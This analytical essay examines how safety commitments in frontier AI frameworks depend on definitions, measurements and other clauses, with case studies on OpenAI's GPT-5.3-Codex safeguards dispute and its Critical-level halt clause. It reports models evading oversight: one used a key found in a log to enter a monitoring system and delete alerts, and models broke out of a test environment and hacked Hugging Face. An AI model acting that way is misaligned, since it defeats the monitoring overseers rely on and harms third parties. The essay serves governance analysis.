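# Hidden dependencies between safety commitments in frontier AI frameworks

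## How safety commitments depend on one another

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish safety commitments, which state what they will or won't do to keep those models from causing serious harm. Many of these commitments are conditional. For example, a company might write on page 3 of its policy that high-risk models get safeguard S, and on page 9 define a high-risk model as one that can give a beginner useful help towards making a biological weapon. Suppose the company later edits page 9 so that a model counts as high-risk only if it can guide a beginner through the whole job. Although page 3 hasn't changed, the company no longer has to apply safeguard S to a model that gives useful but partial help.

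A safety framework is a document in which a company sets out which AI risks it tracks, at what levels, and what it will do at each level. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework. Most of these levels are capability thresholds, which describe dangerous abilities that require stronger safeguards once a model has them. To find out whether a model has reached a threshold, the company runs evaluations, which test what the model can do or help a person do.

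### Where the if-then form came from

METR, a nonprofit then called ARC Evals that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of a responsible scaling policy in 2023. Anthropic was the first company to adopt one, and its *Responsible Capability Scaling* dates the policy to 19 September of that year. A week later, METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) listed what such a policy should contain. A developer should state which observations would make it unsafe to keep scaling up, which protections it needs, how it will test for early warnings, and whether it is prepared to pause if the protections fall behind. It should also ensure that changes to the policy are not rushed or opaque. METR credited much of the design to the researcher Paul Christiano.

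The name "if-then commitments" comes from *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), which asked companies to lay out such commitments until regulation was complete. The paper also called for laws that worked the same way, with strict requirements that would take effect automatically when AI reached certain milestones and relax if progress slowed. Holden Karnofsky, who had worked with METR on the idea, gives the standard wording in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024): "If an AI model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place." If the mitigations are not ready, the developer delays.

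Karnofsky gives an example of an if-then commitment for chemical and biological weapons. It applies if a model's advice could give a malicious person without deep expertise a substantial chance, for instance more than 10%, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The developer may then offer the model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get that advice, and may store the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them. A developer that cannot do both should not deploy the model, or even keep it.

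Much of the appeal of this commitment is that people can agree to it whether they expect such a model within a year or never, because the burdensome safeguards are required only if the model appears. But the commitment then depends almost entirely on judging whether a model has the ability, which developers can only approximate. They can't run the experiment that would settle the question, because it would have novices make and release real weapons, so they use proxy tasks and question sets instead. Karnofsky grants that developers will probably never be able to rule out fully that a model has the ability. He suggests a buffer, so that safeguards are required when tests put a model near the threshold and not only when it has clearly crossed.

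At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish safety frameworks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes if-then commitments as a key part of these frameworks and the basis for many of the actions in them. According to the report, 12 companies published or updated a framework in 2025. That year, several developers applied heightened safeguards under their frameworks as a precaution, because early-warning tests had been triggered or because they could not rule out that a new model had crossed a threshold. How well the frameworks work is still uncertain, partly because few outsiders have checked compliance and no standard external audit exists.

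METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) breaks down twelve policies in more detail. Nine contain capability thresholds, nine set conditions for halting deployment, and eight set conditions for halting development. All twelve provide for updates, including the four that state no condition for halting development.

### How frameworks, safety cases and laws came to refer to one another

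A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The practice comes from industries such as aviation and medical devices, and Bengio, Hinton and colleagues wanted AI developers to carry the burden of proof in the same way. Google DeepMind has since added safety cases to its framework. According to the text METR quotes, a model that has reached one of the company's critical levels can be released to outside users only after a governance body judges the safety case for that level adequate. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, applies the idea at an earlier stage, training. OpenAI wants structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, but it treats a full safety case as a goal and is still developing the framework that would codify the practice.

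Lawmakers mostly built on the frameworks. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework that describes how they set thresholds and apply mitigations. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) explains that companies design the risk practices, while government bodies get powers to verify what companies claim about them. SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. In Europe, companies that sign the Code of Practice supporting the EU AI Act commit to defining risk tiers by model capabilities and to proceeding only if they find the risks acceptable. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* says lawmakers chose this design because they had to work with the industry's existing approach to get any bill passed.

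Laws and company frameworks now refer to each other. SB 53 leaves much of the substance to the company's framework. In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to explain how its practices align with the new laws (OpenAI, 2026). It uses the definitions in the California and EU acts to identify the models it covers. If either legislature amended its definition, the document's scope would change even if OpenAI did not edit it.

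Companies also continue to make voluntary commitments. In September 2026, Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that six companies had signed a White House joint commitment on internal controls and independent audits.

### When a commitment is in force

A commitment is in force when its trigger has occurred, its scope condition holds and its exit condition has not occurred. The trigger is the event or finding that brings the duty into effect, such as a model reaching a capability threshold. The scope condition limits what the duty covers, for instance only models that the company releases to the public. The exit condition ends or suspends the duty. With T, S and E for the three:

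in force = T and S and not E

Microsoft's framework states most of this explicitly in a sentence that METR quotes: if Microsoft identifies a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate, it will pause development and deployment until mitigation practices evolve to meet the risk. Here T is the finding of such a risk, S is whatever the framework covers, and E is the improvement in mitigation.

The pause commitment on page 8 of Microsoft's framework does not specify how much mitigation is sufficient. A nearby passage gives the aim as keeping a model's risk level at medium, which page 11 describes. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, medium means some assistance to an existing expert working on a known threat. The pause therefore seems to depend on the description on page 11. If Microsoft were to reclassify meaningful help to a science graduate from "high" to "medium", fewer models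 would require a pause.

These links are dependencies, meaning that one commitment needs another clause, definition, measurement, document or outside event to have effect. A commitment is silently disabled when a change in one of these elements makes T or S false, makes E true, or leaves the duty with no content, while the commitment's own wording stays the same. A reader can check for this by holding the model and its abilities fixed, restoring the old element, and asking whether the company would then owe the safeguard. In the invented example, it would. A commitment is merely dormant if its trigger has never occurred because no model is dangerous enough yet.

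Dependencies come in five kinds:

- On a definition: the commitment contains a term, such as "high-risk" or "frontier model", whose meaning somebody has fixed on another page or in a statute.
- On a measurement: a test score, an estimate of computing power or a count of months decides whether the trigger has occurred.
- On another document's legal status: a regulator can enforce the duty only if it appears in the document to which the law attaches, or only while some other legal instrument remains in force.
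- On an outside party's conduct: the duty lapses or weakens if a rival company or a government acts, or fails to act, in a certain way.
- On evidence shared with other claims: several arguments for safety rest on the same test result or assumption, so a flaw in it weakens all of them at once.

In version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, the promise to test new models depended partly on how Anthropic estimated effective compute, which combines raw computing power with better training methods. Anthropic promised a comprehensive assessment of any model "notably more capable" than the last one to receive such an assessment. A model met that description after a fourfold increase in effective compute or after six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements. Anthropic counted months because it had no metric for those improvements. If a model reached neither threshold, Anthropic did not have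 to test it further unless the officer in charge of the policy chose to require it. A new way of estimating effective compute could therefore remove the requirement to test a model without any change to the promise itself.

Safety commitments have depended on rivals' behavior from the start. METR's 2023 proposal allowed a developer to keep scaling if other actors' scaling posed unacceptable risks and the developer had exhausted other ways of preventing them. Karnofsky calls such provisions "escape clauses". Under METR's proposal, the developer should tell its employees, its board and state authorities that it was invoking the clause and that its own scaling was no longer safe, which would at least make the exit visible. In April 2025, OpenAI added a related provision to its framework that lets a competitor's release change OpenAI's own commitments. Fortune (2025) reported that the revision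 left room to release a model posing "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one, whereas OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing anything above medium risk.

Sometimes nothing changes, but the parties disagree about whether a condition holds. Gallagher describes two such cases. In August 2025 xAI, the developer of the Grok models, said it would deploy a model only if it lied less than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and said that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. The sentence METR quotes from xAI's framework contains no exception for coding models.

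The other case concerns which model an evaluation covers. Google commits to new evaluations when an update materially improves performance. In February 2026, its updated Deep Think mode scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. A spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google had run further safety tests. When Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro a week after the Deep Think update, Gallagher inferred that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along, which the timing makes plausible but does not prove.

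### Open revision and unstated side effects

A company may weaken a promise openly by announcing the change and giving its reasons, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped its commitment to pause. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, disliked several of the changes but still preferred candour about constraints to promises that the company would not keep. A promise can also weaken as an unstated side effect, when someone changes one element for unrelated reasons and a duty elsewhere lapses unannounced, possibly without anyone at the company noticing.

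Readers often cannot tell from the wording alone which of these happened. The edit to page 9 in the invented example looks the same whether the drafter wanted to end safeguard S or only to tidy a definition. A real dispute of this kind concerns Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, its numbered tiers of protection. In 2023 the company promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. In May 2025 it treated Claude Opus 4 as an ASL-3 model, but its policy contained no public definition of ASL-4. According to *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated and pointed to an October 2024 revision that had changed how the levels worked. The post treats the missing definition as a quiet retreat, while on Anthropic's account it follows from a published revision. The texts are consistent with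 both readings. Choosing between them would require knowing what Anthropic said about the old promise when it made the revision, and whether the drafters had that promise in mind.

Better record-keeping helps with part of this. Anthropic now posts a redline, a copy with the changes marked, beside recent versions of its policy, up to version 3.4 of July 2026. The redline shows which words changed, but readers still have to work out which other clauses relied on those words. It also doesn't show changes outside the policy, such as an amended statute, a rescored benchmark or a rival's release.

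## The dispute over safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026. It was the first model OpenAI treated as having High capability in cybersecurity. Within a week the Midas Project, a group that tracks AI companies' safety promises, accused OpenAI of leaving out safeguards its Preparedness Framework required at that level. OpenAI answered that it owed those safeguards only if the model could also act on its own over long periods, and that this model could not. The two sides disagreed about how to read a clause nobody had edited, specifically whether a phrase in one column of a table limits a duty in the next column.

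### The layout of the framework

The clause comes from version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sorts dangerous abilities into Tracked Categories and Research Categories. The three Tracked Categories are biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. An ability qualifies for tracking if OpenAI can measure it and describe a plausible way for it to lead to severe harm, and if that harm would be new and either immediate or irreversible. Severe harm means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The five Research Categories, which include long-range autonomy, cover abilities that don't meet these criteria but could still contribute to severe harm.

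Each Tracked Category has two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI promises to halt development if a model reaches Critical, the higher of the two. A model reaches High when its abilities significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, and OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards in place before deploying it.

A table gives the details, with a row for each threshold. The row for High cybersecurity capability has three columns after the category's name:

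- Capability threshold: the model removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations. It might automate whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automate finding and exploiting vulnerabilities that matter in practice.
- Associated risk: automated attacks could upset the balance between attackers and defenders. A separate paragraph, which opens "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", adds that a model able to get around OpenAI's own sandboxes or monitoring could leave the company unable to keep track of every other risk.
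- Safeguard guidelines: OpenAI will require security controls, safeguards against misuse for external deployment, and safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment. It will also contribute to better cyberdefense.

Misalignment here means the model itself pursues something its developers did not intend, as opposed to a person misusing the model. Internal deployment means use by OpenAI's staff and systems.

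### Two readings of the High cybersecurity row

The Midas Project reads the misalignment item as written. Neither the item nor the threshold column mentions autonomy. The drafters also limited items explicitly, adding "for external deployment" to one and "for large-scale internal deployment" to another. If they had meant to make autonomy a condition, this was the obvious place to add it. The phrase "in conjunction with" appears in a sentence about how a risk arises, and such a sentence doesn't normally determine when a duty applies.

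OpenAI's reading relies more on the purpose of the table. The heading of the last column describes the safeguards as "risk-specific", and elsewhere in the framework OpenAI commits to working out how a risk could arise in a given deployment before choosing safeguards against it. Only one paragraph in the risk column describes a model acting against OpenAI itself, so the misalignment safeguards presumably address the risk in that paragraph. That risk requires long-range autonomy, so on this view a model without it doesn't pose the risk and doesn't need the safeguards.

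An appendix to the framework makes OpenAI's reading harder to sustain. It lists five claims about a model and lets OpenAI meet the misalignment duty by establishing one or more of them. One is "Lack of Autonomous Capability", for which the appendix suggests using long-range autonomy evaluations to show that the model can't act alone. If the duty covered only models with long-range autonomy, OpenAI could hardly ever establish this claim for a model the duty covered. The claim makes much more sense if the duty covers every High cyber model in large-scale internal use, because OpenAI could then meet it by showing that the model lacks autonomy. This is probably the best textual argument for the Midas Project's reading, although OpenAI describes the appendix as illustrative and wrote it to cover all the Tracked Categories.

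The appendix also shows that the two readings are closer in practice than they first appear. A model that demonstrably lacks autonomy needs no further misalignment safeguards under either reading, but the Midas Project's reading requires OpenAI to demonstrate that the model lacks autonomy.

With C for High cyber capability, A for long-range autonomy and I for large-scale internal use, the Midas Project's reading requires safeguards when C and I hold, and OpenAI's when C, A and I all hold:

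| High cyber (C) | Long-range autonomy (A) | Large-scale internal use (I) | Midas Project's reading | OpenAI's reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | required | required |
| yes | no | yes | required | not required |
| yes | yes or no | no | not required | not required |
| no | yes or no | yes or no | not required | not required |

The readings lead to different conclusions only for a model that has High cyber capability, lacks long-range autonomy, and is in large-scale internal use. OpenAI put GPT-5.3-Codex in that position. The framework doesn't define "large-scale", but OpenAI was monitoring Codex use across the whole company, and its published replies did not argue that this use was too small to count.

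At least one outside reader noticed the problem when the framework came out. A footnote in Zach Stein-Perlman's review of version 2, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, suggests that the misalignment safeguards might apply only alongside long-range autonomy and adds "it's not clear". Stein-Perlman was a harsh critic of OpenAI and had no model release to defend or attack at the time, so the footnote is fairly good evidence that the row really was ambiguous, and also evidence that OpenAI could have found the ambiguity ten months before it mattered.

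### Long-range autonomy as a research category

A second table, which covers the Research Categories, has a row for long-range autonomy. OpenAI defines this as the ability to carry out, without human direction, a long sequence of actions sufficient to realize a High-level threat such as a cyberattack. Under "Potential response", OpenAI says that it will require a misalignment safeguards report if a model has High or Critical capability in any Tracked Category.

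Safeguards are measures that limit what a model can do, such as a monitor that blocks harmful actions or a restriction on which systems the model can reach. A safeguards report is a document for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders. It lists the ways severe harm could happen, matches each to a safeguard, and assesses how well the safeguards work and how much risk remains. OpenAI could therefore write the report without having adequate safeguards, and vice versa.

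It is also unclear when OpenAI must produce the report. Since the row concerns long-range autonomy, the natural reading is that a report is required only for a model that has that ability as well as a High rating. Read literally, however, the sentence requires a report for every model rated High in any category, including all the models OpenAI has treated as High in biology since it launched ChatGPT agent in July 2025.

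In version 1 of its framework, OpenAI tracked a category called Model Autonomy. Version 2 split this category, keeping self-improvement as a Tracked Category and moving long-range autonomy and the ability to replicate and survive independently to the Research Categories. OpenAI said its threat models for the abilities it moved were not yet mature enough for the scrutiny that Tracked Categories receive.

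The split changed what OpenAI had to test. OpenAI promises to run automated evaluations for Tracked Category thresholds on every covered model before deployment, to send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, and to publish its capability evaluations for each Tracked Category. For Research Categories, it promises to develop threat models, advance the science of measurement and share summaries "where feasible". The framework does not require OpenAI to test a particular model for long-range autonomy before release. OpenAI does promise to publish any other context that was decisive in a decision to deploy, which would cover a judgement about autonomy but would not require a test to support it.

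On OpenAI's reading, the requirement for misalignment safeguards depends on long-range autonomy, which the company had no duty to measure. OpenAI could fail to discover that a model had this ability without breaking any promise about testing. The Midas Project's reading avoids this problem because OpenAI would have to run autonomy evaluations if it wanted to use a lack of autonomy to meet its duty to have safeguards.

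The duty to have misalignment safeguards at High cyber capability first appeared in the same edit that demoted long-range autonomy, so the reclassification did not disable an older promise. According to Stein-Perlman, version 1 had only one sentence on misalignment, which applied at the critical level. If OpenAI had kept long-range autonomy as a Tracked Category, it would have had to test GPT-5.3-Codex for it and publish the result. Whether it then owed the safeguards would have depended on that result.

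### What OpenAI found in February 2026

The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report for the model, bases the High cyber rating on three benchmarks. The first is a set of professional-level hacking puzzles. The second, CVE-Bench, tests whether a model can consistently find and exploit real vulnerabilities in web applications. The third, the cyber range, tests whether it can carry out a whole operation in an emulated network. OpenAI had set a threshold for each, and it regards passing all three as necessary but not sufficient for High capability.

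GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three. Its clearest advance was on the cyber range, where it solved 80% of the scenarios (12 of 15), compared with 53% (8 of 15) for GPT-5.2-Codex. A scenario counted as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 16 attempts, so the figure reflects the model's best performance and is weak evidence of its reliability. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model met the definition of High, but treated it as High as a precaution because it could not rule out the possibility.

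OpenAI wrote that it lacked robust evaluations and thresholds for long-range autonomy and "had to lean on proxy evaluations", such as TerminalBench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. It reported no evidence that the model had the autonomy needed for a serious internal attack or any tendency to attempt one.

Some results elsewhere in the card suggest the opposite. In one cyber range scenario, the model had to keep control of a machine over an unstable connection, and OpenAI called its success a sign of stronger long-horizon control. OpenAI wrote that the cyber range results overall suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also tested the model and saw it still making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours of analysis. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), published on the day of the release, said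 AI had progressed to models that can "work autonomously for hours or even days".

One episode comes close to the risk in the disputed row, a model getting around monitoring. In a scenario about evading detection, the model set off so many alerts that the test blocked it from finishing. It then found a key in a log, used it to enter the monitoring system, deleted the alerts and completed the task. OpenAI had not intended this route, and the model failed the scenario once OpenAI closed it. The model was following instructions to attack a simulated network, so the episode is evidence of ability, not misalignment.

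Some evidence also supports OpenAI's position. Irregular, a security company, gave the model multi-stage attack scenarios that required planning, branching decisions and recovery from errors, and the model solved none of them. The definition of long-range autonomy is also demanding. A model could easily be able to work on a codebase for two days but unable to carry out a severe cyberattack with no human direction. The published evidence seems compatible with OpenAI's conclusion but not strong enough to establish it.

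### The accusation and OpenAI's reply

In a note near the end of the card, OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized that the existing wording in our Preparedness Framework is ambiguous". It said readers might think that any internal deployment at High cyber capability needs the safeguards, "regardless of long range autonomy capabilities of a model". Its "intended meaning" was that the safeguards "are needed when High cyber capability occurs 'in conjunction with' long-range autonomy", and it promised to make this more explicit in future versions.

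The note changed nothing if OpenAI's account of its intention is right, but if the Midas Project's reading was correct when OpenAI published the framework, the note ended a duty without changing the wording of the row, because the note was in a different document. Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed amendments and makes recommendations to OpenAI's leadership. The group also decides whether ambiguous cases fall under the framework. But the framework assigns nobody to settle ambiguities about which safeguards a covered model needs. Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, also points out that no independent body exists to resolve such a dispute before a model is released.

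*OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported the Midas Project's main claim, that the High rating had triggered the misalignment safeguards and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before deployment. The group made two further arguments that don't depend on its reading of the row. It said OpenAI could not prove that the model lacked long-range autonomy, because an earlier and less capable OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It also said that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. Tyler Johnston, who founded the group, called the potential violation "especially embarrassing" because California's SB 53, in force since January, lets a company choose its plan and change it as needed, and requires only that the company not violate the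 plan or lie about it.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, disputed that the criteria were ambiguous, writing, "It doesn't look ambiguous to me". He thought OpenAI had neither followed its plan nor updated it before the release, and was claiming ambiguity to avoid admitting this. Gallagher reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, came to the same conclusion. Gallagher adds that OpenAI mentions activating the safeguards associated with High cyber capability in the card's introduction, but says only on page 29 that the measures in place might not seem to meet the framework's standard.

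OpenAI rejected the accusation. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company was confident it had complied with SB 53 and other frontier AI safety laws. The spokesperson said that the model had gone through OpenAI's full testing and governance process, as the system card described, and "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities based on proxy evaluations", and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed that finding.

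In the card, OpenAI also gave a substantive reason for its interpretation. Strong hacking skills remove one obstacle to a model sabotaging research or copying itself out of the company, but the model would also need long-range autonomy and an inclination to try, and OpenAI saw no sign of either. Apollo Research, which tested the model for deception and sabotage, found low rates of covert misbehavior, which supports OpenAI's finding on inclination. It also found a marked rise in the ability to sabotage AI research, and warned that such gains may weaken safety arguments that rest mainly on what a model can't do. OpenAI's argument about autonomy is partly of that kind, although Apollo's sabotage tests were short and simple and don't measure long-range autonomy directly.

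The choice of reading had practical consequences because OpenAI conceded that its existing internal monitoring would not be adequate for a safeguards report on internal deployment. The system reviewed Codex sessions after the fact, so it could not stop harm as it happened. If the Midas Project's reading of the row is right, OpenAI needed something more, such as monitoring that blocks actions, tighter limits on what the model could reach, or a much better supported case that the model lacked autonomy.

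The criticism about timing is hard to answer. In November 2025, OpenAI wrote in the system card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that it expected models to cross the High cybersecurity threshold "in the near future". It then had almost three months to reread the row and fix it.

### Doubt about hacking ability and doubt about autonomy

OpenAI was unsure whether the model met either condition. It assumed that the model had High cyber capability because it couldn't rule that out, but assumed that the model lacked long-range autonomy, even though it had no robust way to measure it. If OpenAI had also assumed autonomy was present unless ruled out, it might well have had to apply the safeguards under its own reading of the row.

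OpenAI could say in partial defense that it applied the same standard to autonomy as to cybersecurity. Its cybersecurity rule did not require a High rating whenever there was any doubt. Earlier models had fallen short on at least one of the three benchmarks, and OpenAI took this, along with other evidence, as grounds for saying they weren't High. It gave GPT-5.3-Codex the precautionary rating only after the model had passed all three. For autonomy, the proxy tests came out negative and the experts agreed.

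That would be the same standard only if OpenAI had decided in advance which proxy score counts as a warning, as it had for the cyber benchmarks. OpenAI says it had no robust thresholds for long-range autonomy, so outsiders can't tell whether the model fell well short of a warning level or came close to one. The Preparedness Framework also treats any one-time test as a lower bound on what a model can do. If that is right, a low proxy score is weak evidence that the model lacks the ability.

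### Action by California's attorney general

California Attorney General Rob Bonta's office told Nolan in February that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. Eight days later, *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (Hu and Dastin, 2026) reported that Bonta said the state had told OpenAI of its "ongoing interest" in the company's safety efforts. Bonta linked this interest to the state's role in overseeing OpenAI's corporate restructuring the year before.

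The argument about autonomy resumed in July 2026, after OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The models reportedly operated on their own for days. Johnston told Nolan (*AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has …*, 2026) that they clearly had long-range autonomy, and asked "so where are the safeguards now". One of the models was GPT-5.6 Sol, from a generation that OpenAI was treating as High in cybersecurity. If Johnston is right about its autonomy, both readings of the row would require misalignment safeguards for its large-scale internal use. The incident provides little evidence about GPT-5.3-Codex, an older and weaker model.

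Bonta opened a formal investigation of the incident in August and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) says the department was also monitoring the wider AI industry's compliance with California law. Bonta sued in mid-November. The California Department of Justice's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) says the alleged deception concerned OpenAI's safety claims. Bonta's office presented the suit as a response to cybersecurity incidents, not to the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, so officials still appear not to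 have answered the February question of what the row requires.

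## OpenAI's promise to halt development at the Critical level

OpenAI's promise to halt development at Critical became relevant six months after the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, which was about safeguards at High. On 7 August 2026 the company announced that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in its upcoming model Astra. Over the next four weeks it kept some work on hold, restarted its largest training run, confirmed the Critical rating and released the model. Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends largely on what it means to have "specified" a standard.

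### The halt clause and the duty to have safeguards

In the table row for Critical cybersecurity capability, OpenAI commits to "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard". The halt starts when a model has Critical capability and ends when OpenAI has written down what the safeguards must achieve. Read literally, the clause would let OpenAI resume development as soon as it finished writing the standards, before it had built any of the safeguards.

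The rows for biology and self-improvement omit the word "standards", so a generous reader could take "specified safeguards" there to mean particular safeguards that OpenAI already has. That reading is hard to apply to the cybersecurity row, and in all three rows "would meet" fits a plan better than a working safeguard. Other companies' halt commitments tend to require more. METR describes the usual commitment as halting if dangerous capabilities emerge before the appropriate mitigations "can be put in place".

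OpenAI makes a separate promise elsewhere in the framework that comes closer to this. A model that reaches Critical must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the associated risks during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. A written standard doesn't satisfy this duty, so the two promises can give different answers about the same model:

| Critical standard written? | Sufficient safeguards in place? | Halt clause | Safeguards duty |
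|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | halt | breached if development continues |
| no | yes | halt | met |
| yes | no | development may resume | breached if development continues |
| yes | yes | development may resume | met |

The safeguards duty provides most of the protection. If OpenAI deleted it and kept the halt clause, the clause would look as strict as before, but OpenAI could end the halt just by producing a document. If OpenAI instead deleted the halt clause, the safeguards duty would still rule out training a Critical model without adequate protection.

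The halt clause adds a condition that outsiders could in principle check, because it depends on whether a standard exists. Whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk is a judgement. The Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, but the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision and may accept whatever risk remains. The board can reverse that decision.

The framework contained no Critical standard, however. The examples in its safeguards appendix and its list of required security practices covered only High capability. OpenAI evidently meant to return to this, since it wrote in Section 4.4, when it had no Critical models, that "we expect to further update this Preparedness Framework before reaching such a level". This is a forecast, so OpenAI would not break a promise if the update came late. But the halt clause relied on something like that update to supply the standard.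 If a model reached Critical first, the clause taken literally would require a halt that could not end until someone wrote the standard.

### The July incident and the words "of all severity levels"

Before OpenAI reported anything about Astra, critics argued that the two models behind the July break-in at Hugging Face had already reached the Critical level. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model, and OpenAI was running both through a cybersecurity evaluation at the time. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the company had reduced the models' safeguards to test their cyber abilities fully, and that nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face.

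OpenAI was treating GPT-5.6 as High, so by its own account the duties for High applied, including the misalignment safeguards it had linked to long-range autonomy in February. Its monitoring did not cover the model that escaped. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said the company had underestimated what the model could do.

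A model can meet the Critical cybersecurity threshold in either of two ways:

- It can find and exploit zero-days, meaning flaws unknown to the software's makers, "of all severity levels" in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention.
- It can devise and carry out new strategies for cyberattacks from start to finish against hardened targets, given only a high-level goal.

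Nathan Calvin of Encode told Nolan that the unreleased model looked "awfully like" it met the criteria. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project agreed that a plain reading would put the models at Critical, but he thought the words "of all severity levels" were open to dispute. The July exploits might not have included the most severe kind, such as one that gives an attacker deep control of a computer's operating system. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network thought that if the incident didn't reach the Critical threshold, OpenAI needed to explain much more about how the threshold worked.

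Johnston's caveat applies only to the zero-day route. A model would also be Critical if it could plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, even if it had never found a severe zero-day. On this second route, reasonable people could disagree about whether Hugging Face was a hardened target and whether the models' strategy was new.

OpenAI did not answer Nolan's question about whether the models were Critical, and said only that it was conducting a review. Two weeks later it wrote that it had assessed its previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High. It did not mention the unreleased model by name, but in September it called Astra the first model it had designated Critical. By OpenAI's account, then, the halt clause never applied to the models involved in the July incident.

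### Doubt about Astra and the August pauses

OpenAI published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) on 7 August, the day after it concluded that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. OpenAI said that Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face incident. It tightened security for its more capable models and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent. It also paused internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet the new controls, but allowed the rest to continue.

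Section 4.4 was the clause most clearly in force at this point. It requires additional safeguards during development for models that "have reached or are forecasted to reach" Critical. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow development until it had the right safeguards in place, as the framework required. These measures fit section 4.4 much better than the halt clause, which would have required OpenAI to stop development.

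OpenAI had not concluded that Astra was Critical, so it could say that the halt clause did not yet apply. In February, however, it had treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it could not rule High out. If it had taken the same precaution with Astra, the halt clause would have covered all further development of the model from 7 August until OpenAI specified a Critical standard.

Some of the pauses had begun earlier and for other reasons. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes several:

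- Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on jobs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed these jobs one by one and let some resume under new controls.
- It paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.
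- It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it did smaller-scale training and tests.
- It kept a significant number of Astra jobs on hold until they met the new security requirements.

OpenAI gave both the July incident and the evidence about Astra as reasons for slowing down. In September it described the two-week pause as following the incident and did not connect it to the Critical threshold. Axios reported that an OpenAI employee told a security conference, in the same week as the Astra finding, that the company had started "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". Much of the slowdown would therefore probably have happened even if the framework had no Critical level. For models rated High, the framework requires security controls during development but no halt.

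At least one measure followed directly from the finding. OpenAI already required its new monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. On 7 August, it extended the requirement to every use of Astra with tools because Astra might be Critical. The company estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the monitored activity.

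### The restart, the Critical rating and the release

OpenAI restarted the large reinforcement learning run on 28 August, four days before it formally rated Astra as Critical, so it could still treat the halt clause as not yet triggered. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the run as training for future versions of Astra and says that it resumed after the company had put new safety and security requirements in place. Some smaller experimental runs stayed on hold. OpenAI justified the restart by pointing to working controls, which are what the safeguards duty requires.

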